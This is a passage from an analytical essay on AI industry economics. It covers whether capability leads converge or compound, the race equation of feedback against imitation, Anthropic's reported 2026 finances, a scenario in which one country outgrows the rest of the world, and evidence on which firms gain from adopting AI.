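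The function log log C grows very slowly, rising by only 0.69 as C goes from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ operations. So an unbounded metric has to be almost flat for a growing difference in spending to stop mattering. The classification stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, but convergence takes longer.

The same models can often be measured on either a bounded or an unbounded scale. Suppose a task requires T correct tokens in a row. When the reducible loss L is small, the model's error rate is about L × T, so halving the error rate means halving L, which takes roughly 90 times as much compute under the scaling law. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so the gap in accuracy closes. But the number of nines in the accuracy (two for 99 percent, three for 99.9 percent) rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and the leader's advantage on that measure grows without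 limit.

In year ten of the earlier example, the gap in loss is less than half its peak, yet the follower's reducible loss is 7.2 times the leader's. On a task where the leader fails once in a thousand attempts, the follower fails about seven times. That may not matter to a user who checks every answer, but a company that runs the task a million times a day would have about 6,000 more failures a day with the follower's model. It still takes the leader almost 12 years of faster spending to get one nine ahead of the follower.

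The length of task a model can complete follows the same pattern. If each step fails independently with probability ε, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. That is about 69 steps at a 1 percent error rate and 693 at 0.1 percent. METR measures this ability as a "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes 50 percent of the time.

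Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with METR's early estimate that time horizons double every seven months. A follower with a fixed budget starts level with the leader at GPT-4, in March 2023, and then moves along the same path at 55 percent of the leader's speed. Their published constants give these results:

| | After four years | After eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's time horizon | 11 hours | 1,325 hours |
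| Follower's time horizon | 1.3 hours | 18 hours |
| Leader's success on one-hour tasks | 89% | 99.8% |
| Follower's success on one-hour tasks | 56% | 92% |

The gap on one-hour tasks shrinks from 33 percentage points to about 7, while the gap in time horizon grows from about ten hours to more than 1,300. These figures are illustrative, and the real trend has been faster. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's later figures, horizons doubled about every three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025.

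A programmer who checks an AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct therefore has little reason to pay for the better of two models once both almost always succeed. But for a programmer who wants to hand over the longest project the AI can finish, the more expensive model keeps getting further ahead. Ho and colleagues' capability scale fits the second case, since it rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute and so has no ceiling.

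### Ceilings on usefulness

Pilz and colleagues describe two kinds of performance ceiling. A model reaches a technical ceiling when it has learned everything it can about a task from its training data. They cite research that found this ceiling only in a simplified experiment and judged most applications to be far from it. A model reaches a practical ceiling when it could still improve but the improvement would have no use. For example, a voice-controlled device that recognises 20 commands would not work better if it understood rare words. Similarly, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so sorting mail does not require an enormous training run.

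At such a ceiling the performance effect fades, because more compute no longer gives the leader a more useful model. The access effect continues, so followers keep getting closer. The leader may still keep its customers through lower costs or by building the model into products they already use, as Google did when it put its Bard chatbot into its search engine and office software. The leader can also run more copies of the model, or faster ones, which would help when scanning millions of files for security flaws. These advantages protect the leader's share of wealth, but they do not make it the only one with the capability.

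Ceilings also depend on the opponent. A cheap smartphone can beat the world chess champion, so for years there has been no point in spending more on a chess program to beat humans, but extra spending can still decide a game between two programs.

### Contests where a small edge is enough

In a zero-sum contest, one side gains what the other loses, so performance matters only relative to an opponent's. Pilz and colleagues give trading, law and entertainment as examples. When two trading firms notice the same small pricing error, the faster one takes the profit and the slower one may get nothing, even if it was only a fraction of a second behind. The gap in earnings then depends very little on the size of the gap in ability.

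Fogelson and colleagues leave what they call positional rewards outside their theorems, because these rewards depend on several developers' performance at once. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the frontier developer can win every time, even as its lead on that metric shrinks towards zero, because it is still slightly ahead at any given date.

Chance makes the result less extreme. In a common model of games, a player's probability of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. A player nine times as strong as its opponent wins 90 percent of the time. Studies of board games have found that strength rises as a power of training compute. If that continues, a leader whose compute grows faster than its follower's will eventually win almost every game between them, even though both already beat any human. Gundlach and colleagues expect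 diminishing returns to reappear as play approaches perfection, and in games such as chess, near-perfect players can draw.

Trading fits the winner-takes-all description better than litigation does. A slightly better legal brief can win a whole case, but it should usually raise the chance of winning by only a little, because the facts, the law and the judge often matter more. A large firm that fights thousands of similar cases could still profit from that small increase.

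Who profits from the best model depends on who has access to it as well as on how capable it is. If a developer sells the model to both sides of a lawsuit, neither gains an edge, but either would be at a disadvantage without it, and the developer earns money from both. If the developer keeps the model for its own trading, it collects the trading profits. Either way, the owner of the frontier model benefits, at least until a second developer offers one just as good.

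### When models learn from more than human text

The convergence model assumes that leader and follower are both learning to predict the same fixed body of human text. As models improve, they learn rarer and narrower patterns in it, and less remains to learn. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training data generated by AI models) could change this. A model that learns from its own checked solutions can go beyond the examples people have written. Producing this training data takes compute, and the developer can keep it private, so a leader's extra spending may let its model learn different things from a follower's, as well as learn the same things more thoroughly.

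The record since 2023 considerably strengthens this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly the same for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. A follower that matched OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2025 could therefore still have been far less capable, as GPT-4o was compared with o3.

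Reinforcement learning might still run into diminishing returns of its own. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 forum comment, suggested that developers were getting a one-time gain from raising spending on reinforcement learning from very little to about the level of pretraining. It argued that once spending on the two was equal, the earlier trend would resume, with progress less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

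Data from individual companies point to a longer-lasting change, but one that followers can share. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, a later entry compares the capability scores of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Each company's rate was roughly steady before and after the change. The entry suggests that Anthropic got the same speed-up from reinforcement learning, but later. On that reading, OpenAI's early discovery gave it about a year of faster progress than Anthropic, and the advantage ended when Anthropic began improving at least as fast. The data are sparse, and others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to the help its researchers get from AI.

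The gains are also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception was based on WeirdML, a set of programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on work that calls for judgement and asked some of them to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Heavy spending on practice seems most likely to extend a lead in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

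Pretraining itself may yield larger gains than the convergence model implies. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a report on OpenAI's figures for the Chinese news site DoNews, lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, models gained transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, and at about 0.76 they began solving long-standing open problems. OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they are not directly comparable with those in the scaling law. Even so, a gap of only 0.08 separated two generations of models, and the gap that remains after ten years in the convergence example is about the same size.

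Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's data, so it is hard to say how close the company is to exhausting its gains. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 29 percent of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.4, but 58 percent if it is 0.65. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little test text that its models had not already seen.

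Further spending could pay off even if loss stopped falling. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic also found no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. The mathematics of convergence is sound for a fixed body of text, but it is a poor guide to the next few years of competition between companies because they are changing what their models learn.

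### Which capabilities spread

A capability is likely to spread if better performance stops adding value past a level that many developers will eventually reach. It is likely to stay concentrated if users keep gaining from better performance, or if the best performer takes the reward.

| Use | What determines its value | Likely result as costs fall |
|---|---|---|
| Reading handwriting, filtering routine messages | Accuracy, up to a practical ceiling | Spreads widely |
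| Guiding a novice through a fixed dangerous procedure | Passing a threshold | Spreads after a delay |
| Completing long software or research projects | Length and reliability, with no clear ceiling | The best performance stays concentrated |
| Trading, or attacking a defended computer network | Performance relative to an opponent | The leader keeps most of the advantage |

The second row matters most for containment. Fogelson and colleagues' examples are reproducing a software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign and helping someone carry out a dangerous biological protocol. Much of the harm becomes possible once a model can do these tasks reliably, and the model can still do them when a better one exists elsewhere.

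A single field can include some capabilities that level off and others that keep improving with compute. A phishing message can only get so convincing, but more compute may keep increasing the number of targets an attacker can reach and the speed with which it adapts to their defences. Small groups could then acquire the basic ability while the largest spenders kept the advantage in scale. Whether that makes everyone safer depends on whether those spenders use their advantage for defence, and on whether defence is possible. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

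If the leader keeps its best methods secret, the gap on a bounded metric takes longer to close. Fogelson and colleagues show that it still closes eventually as long as some progress reaches everyone, but their theorem puts no limit on how long that takes. The gap usually widens before it narrows, and a leader could earn a great deal in the meantime.

Those earnings also determine whether the leader's spending can keep growing. In the convergence example, the leader's training budget would reach $195 billion by year 15, which it could afford only if customers paid enough for the improvements. Fogelson and colleagues therefore single out revenue as an especially important measure of AI capability. If customers decide that a cheaper model is good enough, the leader's budget stops growing faster than its rivals' budgets, and the gap in compute may shrink along with the gap in performance.

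## How a lead can feed on itself, and when imitation closes it

A leader's budget grows with money from customers and investors, and success tends to attract more of both. A strong model also helps its developer build the next one, so a lead can produce a larger lead. Imitation tends to narrow the lead, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. The lead keeps growing only while the leader's advantages outweigh the effect of imitation.

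### Money, compute and customers

Anthropic gave the first detailed look at its finances in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic brought in less than 70 cents of revenue per dollar of compute costs in the last quarter of 2025, but more than two dollars in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6 billion and compute costs were $5.6 billion. The number of businesses paying it over $100,000 a year had grown from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900.

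This is roughly what economies of scale would produce, but the improvement in Anthropic's ratio could have other causes too, such as lower running costs or a shift towards customers who pay more. Korinek and Vipra also expect large economies of scope. A single model can edit text, plan holidays and check code, so the developer can spread the cost of pretraining across many industries as well as many customers.

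Investors provide money on top of what customers pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in cash. Analysts expected its share sale to bring in about $100 billion more. Anthropic reported an $80 billion loss for the first half of 2026, mostly because investors' notes that convert into shares had risen in value. Without that and other non-cash charges, it made an operating profit of $1.62 billion. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's $42 billion loss for 2025 was also mostly an accounting charge.

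Most of the strain on Anthropic's cash is still to come. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, and it spent only $482 million on capital goods. Its spending was low because partners such as Microsoft usually buy the chips and other equipment, which make up about 80 percent of the cost of a data centre, and Anthropic pays to use them. Its contracts for this capacity total $630 billion, of which it cannot cancel about $441 billion. Tully adds that Anthropic has begun to buy chips itself for some data centres, which will put more of the cost on its own accounts.

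At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic would need about six and a half years of sales to cover its $441 billion in commitments. Those commitments let it grow faster than a cautious rival, but they could ruin it if growth stopped, because the payments would stay fixed while revenue fell.

Growth slowed in the third quarter, when revenue rose 45 percent to $16.8 billion after more than doubling in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mostly to users disliking several versions of Claude Opus and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Customers evidently could move some of their spending to a rival with a better model within months, so revenue is a weaker source of lasting advantage for an early leader than it looks in a good quarter.

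### Research done with the company's own models

Korinek and Vipra describe another feedback loop, one that older digital businesses lacked. A laboratory with better AI models than its competitors can use them to develop the next version faster. In their extreme case, a model improves itself without human help and the leader leaves everyone else behind, provided further progress doesn't become harder too quickly. Their best evidence, in 2024, was that AI generated more than a quarter of the new code at Google.

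By 2026 the evidence was much stronger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. But research involves more than code, and a programmer with an AI agent may write more code than a project needs. METR's assessment of Anthropic measured the progress of the models themselves. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

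METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to help from AI. If so, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. The estimate of the total speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models.

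A company gains on its rivals only if AI speeds up its research more than theirs. If the leader's internal models double its research pace, and the models available to its follower multiply the follower's pace by 1.8, the leader's pace relative to the follower's rises by 11 percent. The leader narrows the difference between the two speedups by selling its best model to everyone, since competitors' engineers can use it too, and widens it by keeping that model in-house for a time.

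METR's team reviewed performance data for some models that Anthropic had not released. But METR did not have unrestricted access to them, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much better they are than the public ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though the risk of catastrophe from them was low. By Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share filing, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI develop its own successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

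### Concentration, entry and the commodity argument

If all these loops are strong, one or two companies should end up with most of the market. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platform markets of the early 2000s, where many firms competed at a loss for years until one or a few survived and began to earn monopoly profits. The survivors benefited from economies of scale, network effects, user data, and customers' reluctance to switch. Network effects are much weaker in AI, because a person using ChatGPT gains little when somebody else joins. User data improve models but are not the main source of their quality. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Korinek and Vipra cite, has shown that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if each additional batch adds less than the last.

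Their argument relies more on the cost of training. Spending on frontier models is roughly tripling every year, so a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. Suppose customers pay $100 billion more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $25 billion on training. The market can then support four developers. If training costs triple while that surplus doubles, it can support only two. The number of developers therefore depends on whether the market grows as fast as training costs, which Korinek and Vipra leave open.

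Their own survey of the market showed little sign of a lasting monopoly. When they wrote the first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large technical lead. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, had 69 percent of the market. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4. In tests where people chose the better of two answers, OpenAI's best model beat Google's only about 55 percent of the time. OpenAI also cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent in less than 20 months.

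Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which firms selling nearly identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of one more unit. This is good for customers but leaves firms no money for training. Fierce price competition in 2024 is therefore consistent with concentration later, once investors stop covering the losses. Some consolidation had already begun, as Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in a $650 million licensing deal, Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai.

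Elon Musk's company xAI had one of the three best models within 17 months of its founding in March 2023. Korinek and Vipra take this as proof that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. The example weakens the case that starting early is an advantage, but strengthens the case that having capital is one, because most of the world could not have paid for what Musk did.

Grogan argued in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (March 2026) that capital was not much protection either. On his account, models had become a commodity. Open-weight models performed as well as commercial ones for most tasks, the training text came mostly from the public internet, and published methods let DeepSeek train its models cheaply. GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, so capability no longer depended on larger training runs. He expected profits to go to the companies that build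 products from models.

Grogan attributes the high valuations of AI companies to circular financing. A cloud company invests in a developer, which spends much of the money on the cloud company's chips and data centres. The cloud company books that spending as revenue, and its stake gains value when the next investors pay a higher price. Amazon, for example, had put $8 billion into Anthropic by late 2024 and valued its stake at $60.6 billion in February 2026. An investor that also sells the computing power has little reason to press the developer to use less of it.

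Anthropic's later accounts count against the first part of this argument. They show the company charging twice what its compute costs, which a seller of a commodity should not be able to do. They also show that it has almost all of its investors' money left, which would not be the case if it relied on that money to operate. Grogan was closer to right about pretraining, as the large gains from reinforcement learning show, but the spending moved to other stages of development instead of ending. The circular arrangement also survives in a milder form, since some of Anthropic's partners own shares in it and also rent data centres to it. If customer demand fell short, those partners would lose money on both the shares and the empty data centres.

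*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives switching costs as one reason customers would pay a premium when a free model is nearly as good. These costs build up as a business learns to work with one family of models. In the paper's mathematical model, an established developer sets its price and decides how much to publish, knowing that a rival will arrive in the next period.

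If customers learn little of this kind, the developer publishes everything, charges a high price and accepts that they will leave. If they learn more, it publishes less, because its documentation would also help them adapt the rival's model. If they learn a great deal, it lowers the price to win early users, who then find it hard to leave, so it can publish more again. A law that requires full openness can backfire in this last case, because the developer can no longer keep its customers and so stops offering the low price.

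The model does not measure how much customers of real AI companies learn, and Xu and colleagues find that a company's hold on its customers weakens if they can carry their experience over to another supplier. This customer learning protects a company's income but does not help it stay at the frontier.

### An equation for the race

A simple equation can represent the contest between feedback and imitation. Let G be the gap in capability between the leader and the follower, in points on some scale. Each month it changes by:

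change in G = a + kG − dG

The leader's fixed edge, a, is what it gains each month from advantages that do not depend on being ahead, such as having more capital. Being ahead adds a further kG, where G is the gap, through the extra revenue that goes to the best model and the research that a better model makes possible. Imitation removes dG each month, as the follower learns from the leader's products, publications and former employees.

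If k is smaller than d, imitation grows faster than feedback as the gap widens, and the gap settles at a ÷ (d − k), where the follower recovers as much each month as the leader gains. With a = 0.5, d = 0.10 and k = 0.02, that is 0.5 ÷ 0.08, or 6.25 points. At that gap, the leader gains 0.5 points a month from its fixed edge and 0.125 from feedback, and the follower recovers 0.625 by imitation. Without feedback the gap would settle at 5 points, so feedback makes the lead a quarter larger.

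If k rises to 0.12, each point of lead adds more than imitation takes away, so the gap grows without limit and at an increasing speed.

| Months after starting level | Gap if k = 0.02 | Gap if k = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| 24 | 5.3 | 15.4 |
| 60 | 6.2 | 58.0 |
| Long run | 6.25 | No limit |

After a year the two races look fairly similar, so we can't tell from a short record of leads and lags which kind we are watching, especially when the measurements are noisy. Near the threshold, a small change in k also has a large effect on the outcome. The gap settles at 25 points when k is 0.08 and at 50 when k is 0.09.

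When k is below d, the final gap does not depend on the size of the early lead. A company that starts 20 points ahead ends up with the same 6.25-point gap as one that starts level. If its fixed edge disappears because a rival raises as much money, the gap shrinks toward zero, halving about every nine months. Moving first then gives only a temporary benefit, and the leader needs a continuing advantage in resources to stay ahead. When k is above d, any early lead keeps growing, even without a fixed edge.

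Korinek and Vipra discuss some policies that would change these numbers. Compulsory sharing of research results would raise d. Giving outsiders quick access to the leaders' best tools would lower k, because rivals could use those tools in their own research. Both policies would spread dangerous capabilities as well as useful ones, so Korinek and Vipra attach safety conditions to them.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a closely related equation to study a pause in AI development. In its model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share, d, of the gap each month. If the leader advances at a steady speed v and the follower's own research at a steady speed r, the gap settles at (v − r) ÷ d. This matches the equation above, with v − r as the fixed edge and no feedback.

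If the leader stops, diffusion in the equation is fast at first and then slows because less remains to copy, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. Gan starts from a scenario in which the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had halted. This implies that the follower copies 10.6 percent of the gap each month, and that copying supplies 81 percent of its progress at the start. The six and 12 months are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 10.6 percent is not a measurement. In a simpler version with constant speeds, the share due to copying would be 94 percent if the original lead were four months, and 58 percent if it were eight.

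Gan's full model adds feedback and covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. By the end, the same amount of compute produces research ten times as fast because better models do more of the work. In the race equation, his constants imply a k of about 0.03 a month at the start, well below the rate of imitation, but k exceeds that rate after about 12 months and reaches about 0.8 by the end.

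If both sides develop at full speed, the capability gap on Gan's scale grows roughly elevenfold in those 18 months. The time lag shrinks slightly, from six months to about five, because the leader advances so quickly in the last few months. Once AI is speeding up research, a steady time lag is therefore poor evidence that a lead has stopped growing, since five months can represent a far larger difference in capability than before. These results depend on numbers that Gan chose to illustrate a scenario, especially the tenfold increase in research speed.

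The result also depends on compute. If the follower had as much as the leader, it would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

This kind of feedback could operate across a whole economy. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage, technological or otherwise, large enough to let its holder completely dominate the world. People usually imagine a military route to it, but Davidson considers an economic one in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. A country might, without attacking anyone, grow until everyone else produced a negligible share of the world's output.

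Ordinary growth does not have this effect. If two countries both double their output every 30 years, the richer one stays richer by the same ratio. Davidson argues that growth could become faster and faster once AI and robots can do all human work. A country could then turn output into more workers by building more machines, and those workers would produce more output. He represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

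Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − cY₀t)

Y₀ is the country's output at the start, Y is its current output, t is time and c is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is c × Y, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose one country has 60 percent of world output and grows by 3 percent a year at first, while another has 40 percent and grows by 2 percent. The first has 69 percent of the total after 20 years, 86 percent after 30 and 98 percent after 33. Soon afterwards the formula gives infinite output, so it can hold only until physical limits slow growth.

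Trade is the first obstacle to a self-reinforcing lead. Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest on its own. Davidson thinks an AI leader might reach that share. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would bring the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

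No country is self-sufficient, either. Making advanced chips takes many steps in many countries, and if the United States were cut off from the Dutch company ASML, which makes essential machinery, it would have to rediscover decades of engineering. Davidson replies that the loss could be short-lived. If an end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained, and it would soon recover if the economy doubled every year or faster. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that preserved its lead.

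He finds diffusion much harder to answer. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. The leader has to invent new technology, while others can copy it by buying a robot and taking it apart. Businesses in the leading country would also want to sell abroad, because AI is worth most in combination with factories, materials and workers, and most of those are elsewhere. For example, if American AI tells workers in German factories how to build better robots, those robots will be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid profitable sales, which would make its own citizens poorer for a time.

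A bloc that tried to outgrow the rest would set a precedent that some of its members could later use against the others. If 51 people out of 100 could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson does not find this argument decisive, because a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country has a government to prevent a split.

He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely form is an extension of the controls that America and its allies now place on chip exports to authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try to block diffusion. Without such an effort, competition among the leader's own companies would spread the technology. In the race equation, the country would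 have to lower d deliberately, which would considerably reduce its income.

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have vastly more energy than countries that did not. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources. Even if it could not, a country that had reached 90 percent of output by other means could make that share permanent before others caught up.

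Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the world, though he calls the idea surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It would then have to build up more physical capital than the roughly $400 trillion everyone else owns before a competitor matched its models. If it started with $1 trillion of machines that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AI can match human workers, and at that rate the company would have less than $2 trillion after the same nine months. He later judged a much faster doubling more plausible if a burst of progress in AI software came first.

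A company would have one advantage over a country: it can decline a sale that would help a competitor. A country contains many companies, and each gains from making such a sale even if the country as a whole loses its lead.

### Copying when machines do the research

Davidson's doubts about secrecy are based on research done by people, who change jobs, talk to friends and sometimes spy. If AI systems did nearly all the research, far fewer people would know anything worth leaking, and a foreign government could not place a spy among those systems. The leader's AI systems might also be better at defending its computers than a follower's were at breaking in. So automation could make imitation harder, as well as strengthening the feedback that lets a lead grow.

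Faster research would widen the lead even if nothing else changed. Suppose automated research multiplies the leader's fixed edge by 100, while human engineers abroad still need months to take a new product apart and learn how it works. With imitation at 10 percent a month and no feedback, the gap in the race equation would settle at 500 points instead of 5. By the time the engineers had copied a design, the leader would have replaced it many times.

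But followers would have AI too. If their copying also became 100 times as fast, the gap would settle at 5 points again. Copying should benefit from automation at least as much as invention does, because the copier starts with a working product or a published result, as o1's imitators did. How much followers could speed up would depend on how good their AI was at the time. A follower six months behind ordinarily has nearly the same tools as the leader, but in the last months of a period like Gan's, that lag could leave it with AI too weak to help it understand what it was copying.

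The leader's commercial policy might decide whether imitation closes the lead. Two competing companies in the leading country would both want to sell their models abroad, and foreign engineers could use those models to study the leader's other products. A company with no domestic rival could refuse to let its models be used that way. Some foreign firms would still have bargaining power. ASML could withhold its knowledge of chipmaking machinery until the leader offered a good price, or wait half a year and deal with the follower. A leader with far better AI might find a way to do without ASML, but the time this took would shorten its lead.

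## What early adopters and investors with capital gain

Most companies and investors use AI in their own businesses, or own shares, chips, power stations or land that AI makes more valuable, rather than competing to develop it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel note that most of the growth the railways made possible went to people who could trade goods more cheaply, rather than to the railways' engineers and owners. If AI follows that pattern, using it early or owning the assets it depends on could affect a person's share of wealth more than developing it would.

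### Which companies adopt AI first

In the 2010s, a company that wanted to use AI usually had to hire specialists. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues counted those specialists in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), using 180 million job advertisements and the job histories of 535 million people. Among listed American companies outside the technology sector, large companies and those with plenty of cash increased their share of AI workers fastest between 2010 and 2018. Research spending, productivity and profit margins did not reliably predict which companies would invest in AI.

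Large firms still use AI more than small ones, even though companies can now buy it as a subscription. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) used an annual survey of about 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024. When firms were weighted by the value they produced, 45 percent of those with more than 250 employees used AI or big data analytics, compared with 24 percent of those with 10 to 49.

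*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared listed American companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, with those that had not. The median buyer had revenue of about $2.3 billion in 2024, and the median non-buyer had $210 million. All five researchers worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors, and their data miss companies that use a competitor's model.

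Among otherwise similar companies, those with more buildings and equipment per employee were less likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise. Buyers had typically spent more on research, sales and administration in earlier years, which may have helped them reorganise work around a new tool. Among buyers, the largest companies used the product less per employee.

Few of America's largest listed companies have put AI at the core of their business. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model to score these companies' annual reports from 1 (no current use of AI) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). In 2025, 11 percent scored a 5. Another 10 percent scored a 4, which meant they used AI in production and expected financial results from it. Technology companies made up two thirds of those two groups.

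### Whether AI makes them grow

Babina and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI hiring over eight years was associated with 19.5 percent more sales, 18.1 percent more employees and a 22.3 percent higher market value. The growth came from new products. Sales per worker did not change, so these companies grew without becoming more efficient. Companies that adopt AI also tend to be well managed and well financed, so they might have grown quickly without it.

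When Babina and colleagues split the companies into thirds by size, AI hiring was associated with about 20 percent more sales in the largest third and no extra sales in the smallest. Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated. The researchers suggest that large companies benefit more because they have more data.

They tested for selection in two ways. First, they found that the companies had not been growing unusually fast before they hired AI specialists, and that the extra growth appeared two to three years afterwards. Second, they looked at companies that had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research. These companies could hire AI graduates more easily once demand took off, and they grew faster too. This makes it more likely that AI caused the growth, provided the universities did not help the companies in some other way. The universities'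 general strength in computer science and their overall rankings did not explain the result.

The European figures show how much selection can matter. Among firms in the same country, sector, size class and age group, those using AI had 16 percent more revenue per worker. The difference shrank to about 3 percent once Aldasoro and colleagues controlled for investment, profitability, debt and total assets. To isolate the effect of AI, they then replaced each European firm's use of AI with that of its five closest American matches, because European conditions should not have influenced the American firms' decisions. They estimated a gain of 4 percent, mostly in medium and large firms.

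Selection probably accounts for part of that 4 percent. The researchers matched firms partly on whether they innovated and monitored their performance, so a well-run European firm was more likely to be matched with American firms that used AI. Its higher productivity could come from good management rather than AI. Employment did not fall, and wages per employee were about 3 percent higher, so workers seem to have received part of any gain from AI.

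Randomised experiments avoid selection bias. In the best one so far, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026, *Mapping AI into Production*) studied 515 small, fast-growing start-ups and told a random group of them how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. That group found 44 percent more uses for AI, earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest, and wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment. Its demand for workers did not change. The largest gains went to the top tenth of companies, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical start-up can expect.

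These start-ups gained from information that cost almost nothing to pass on. Competitors can learn the same methods, so a company is less likely to profit for long from knowing how to use AI. The start-ups' gains also suggest that AI can partly replace the capital a young company would otherwise have to raise.

*AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) likewise found no special advantage for large or well-financed companies. Companies of all sizes that adopted AI products went on to file more patents than those that didn't. Early customers of ChatGPT Enterprise don't seem to have gained much of a head start in using it either. Their use grew about fourfold between June 2025 and March 2026, but growth sped up in early 2026 for both old and new customers, probably because of something that affected all of them, such as better models.

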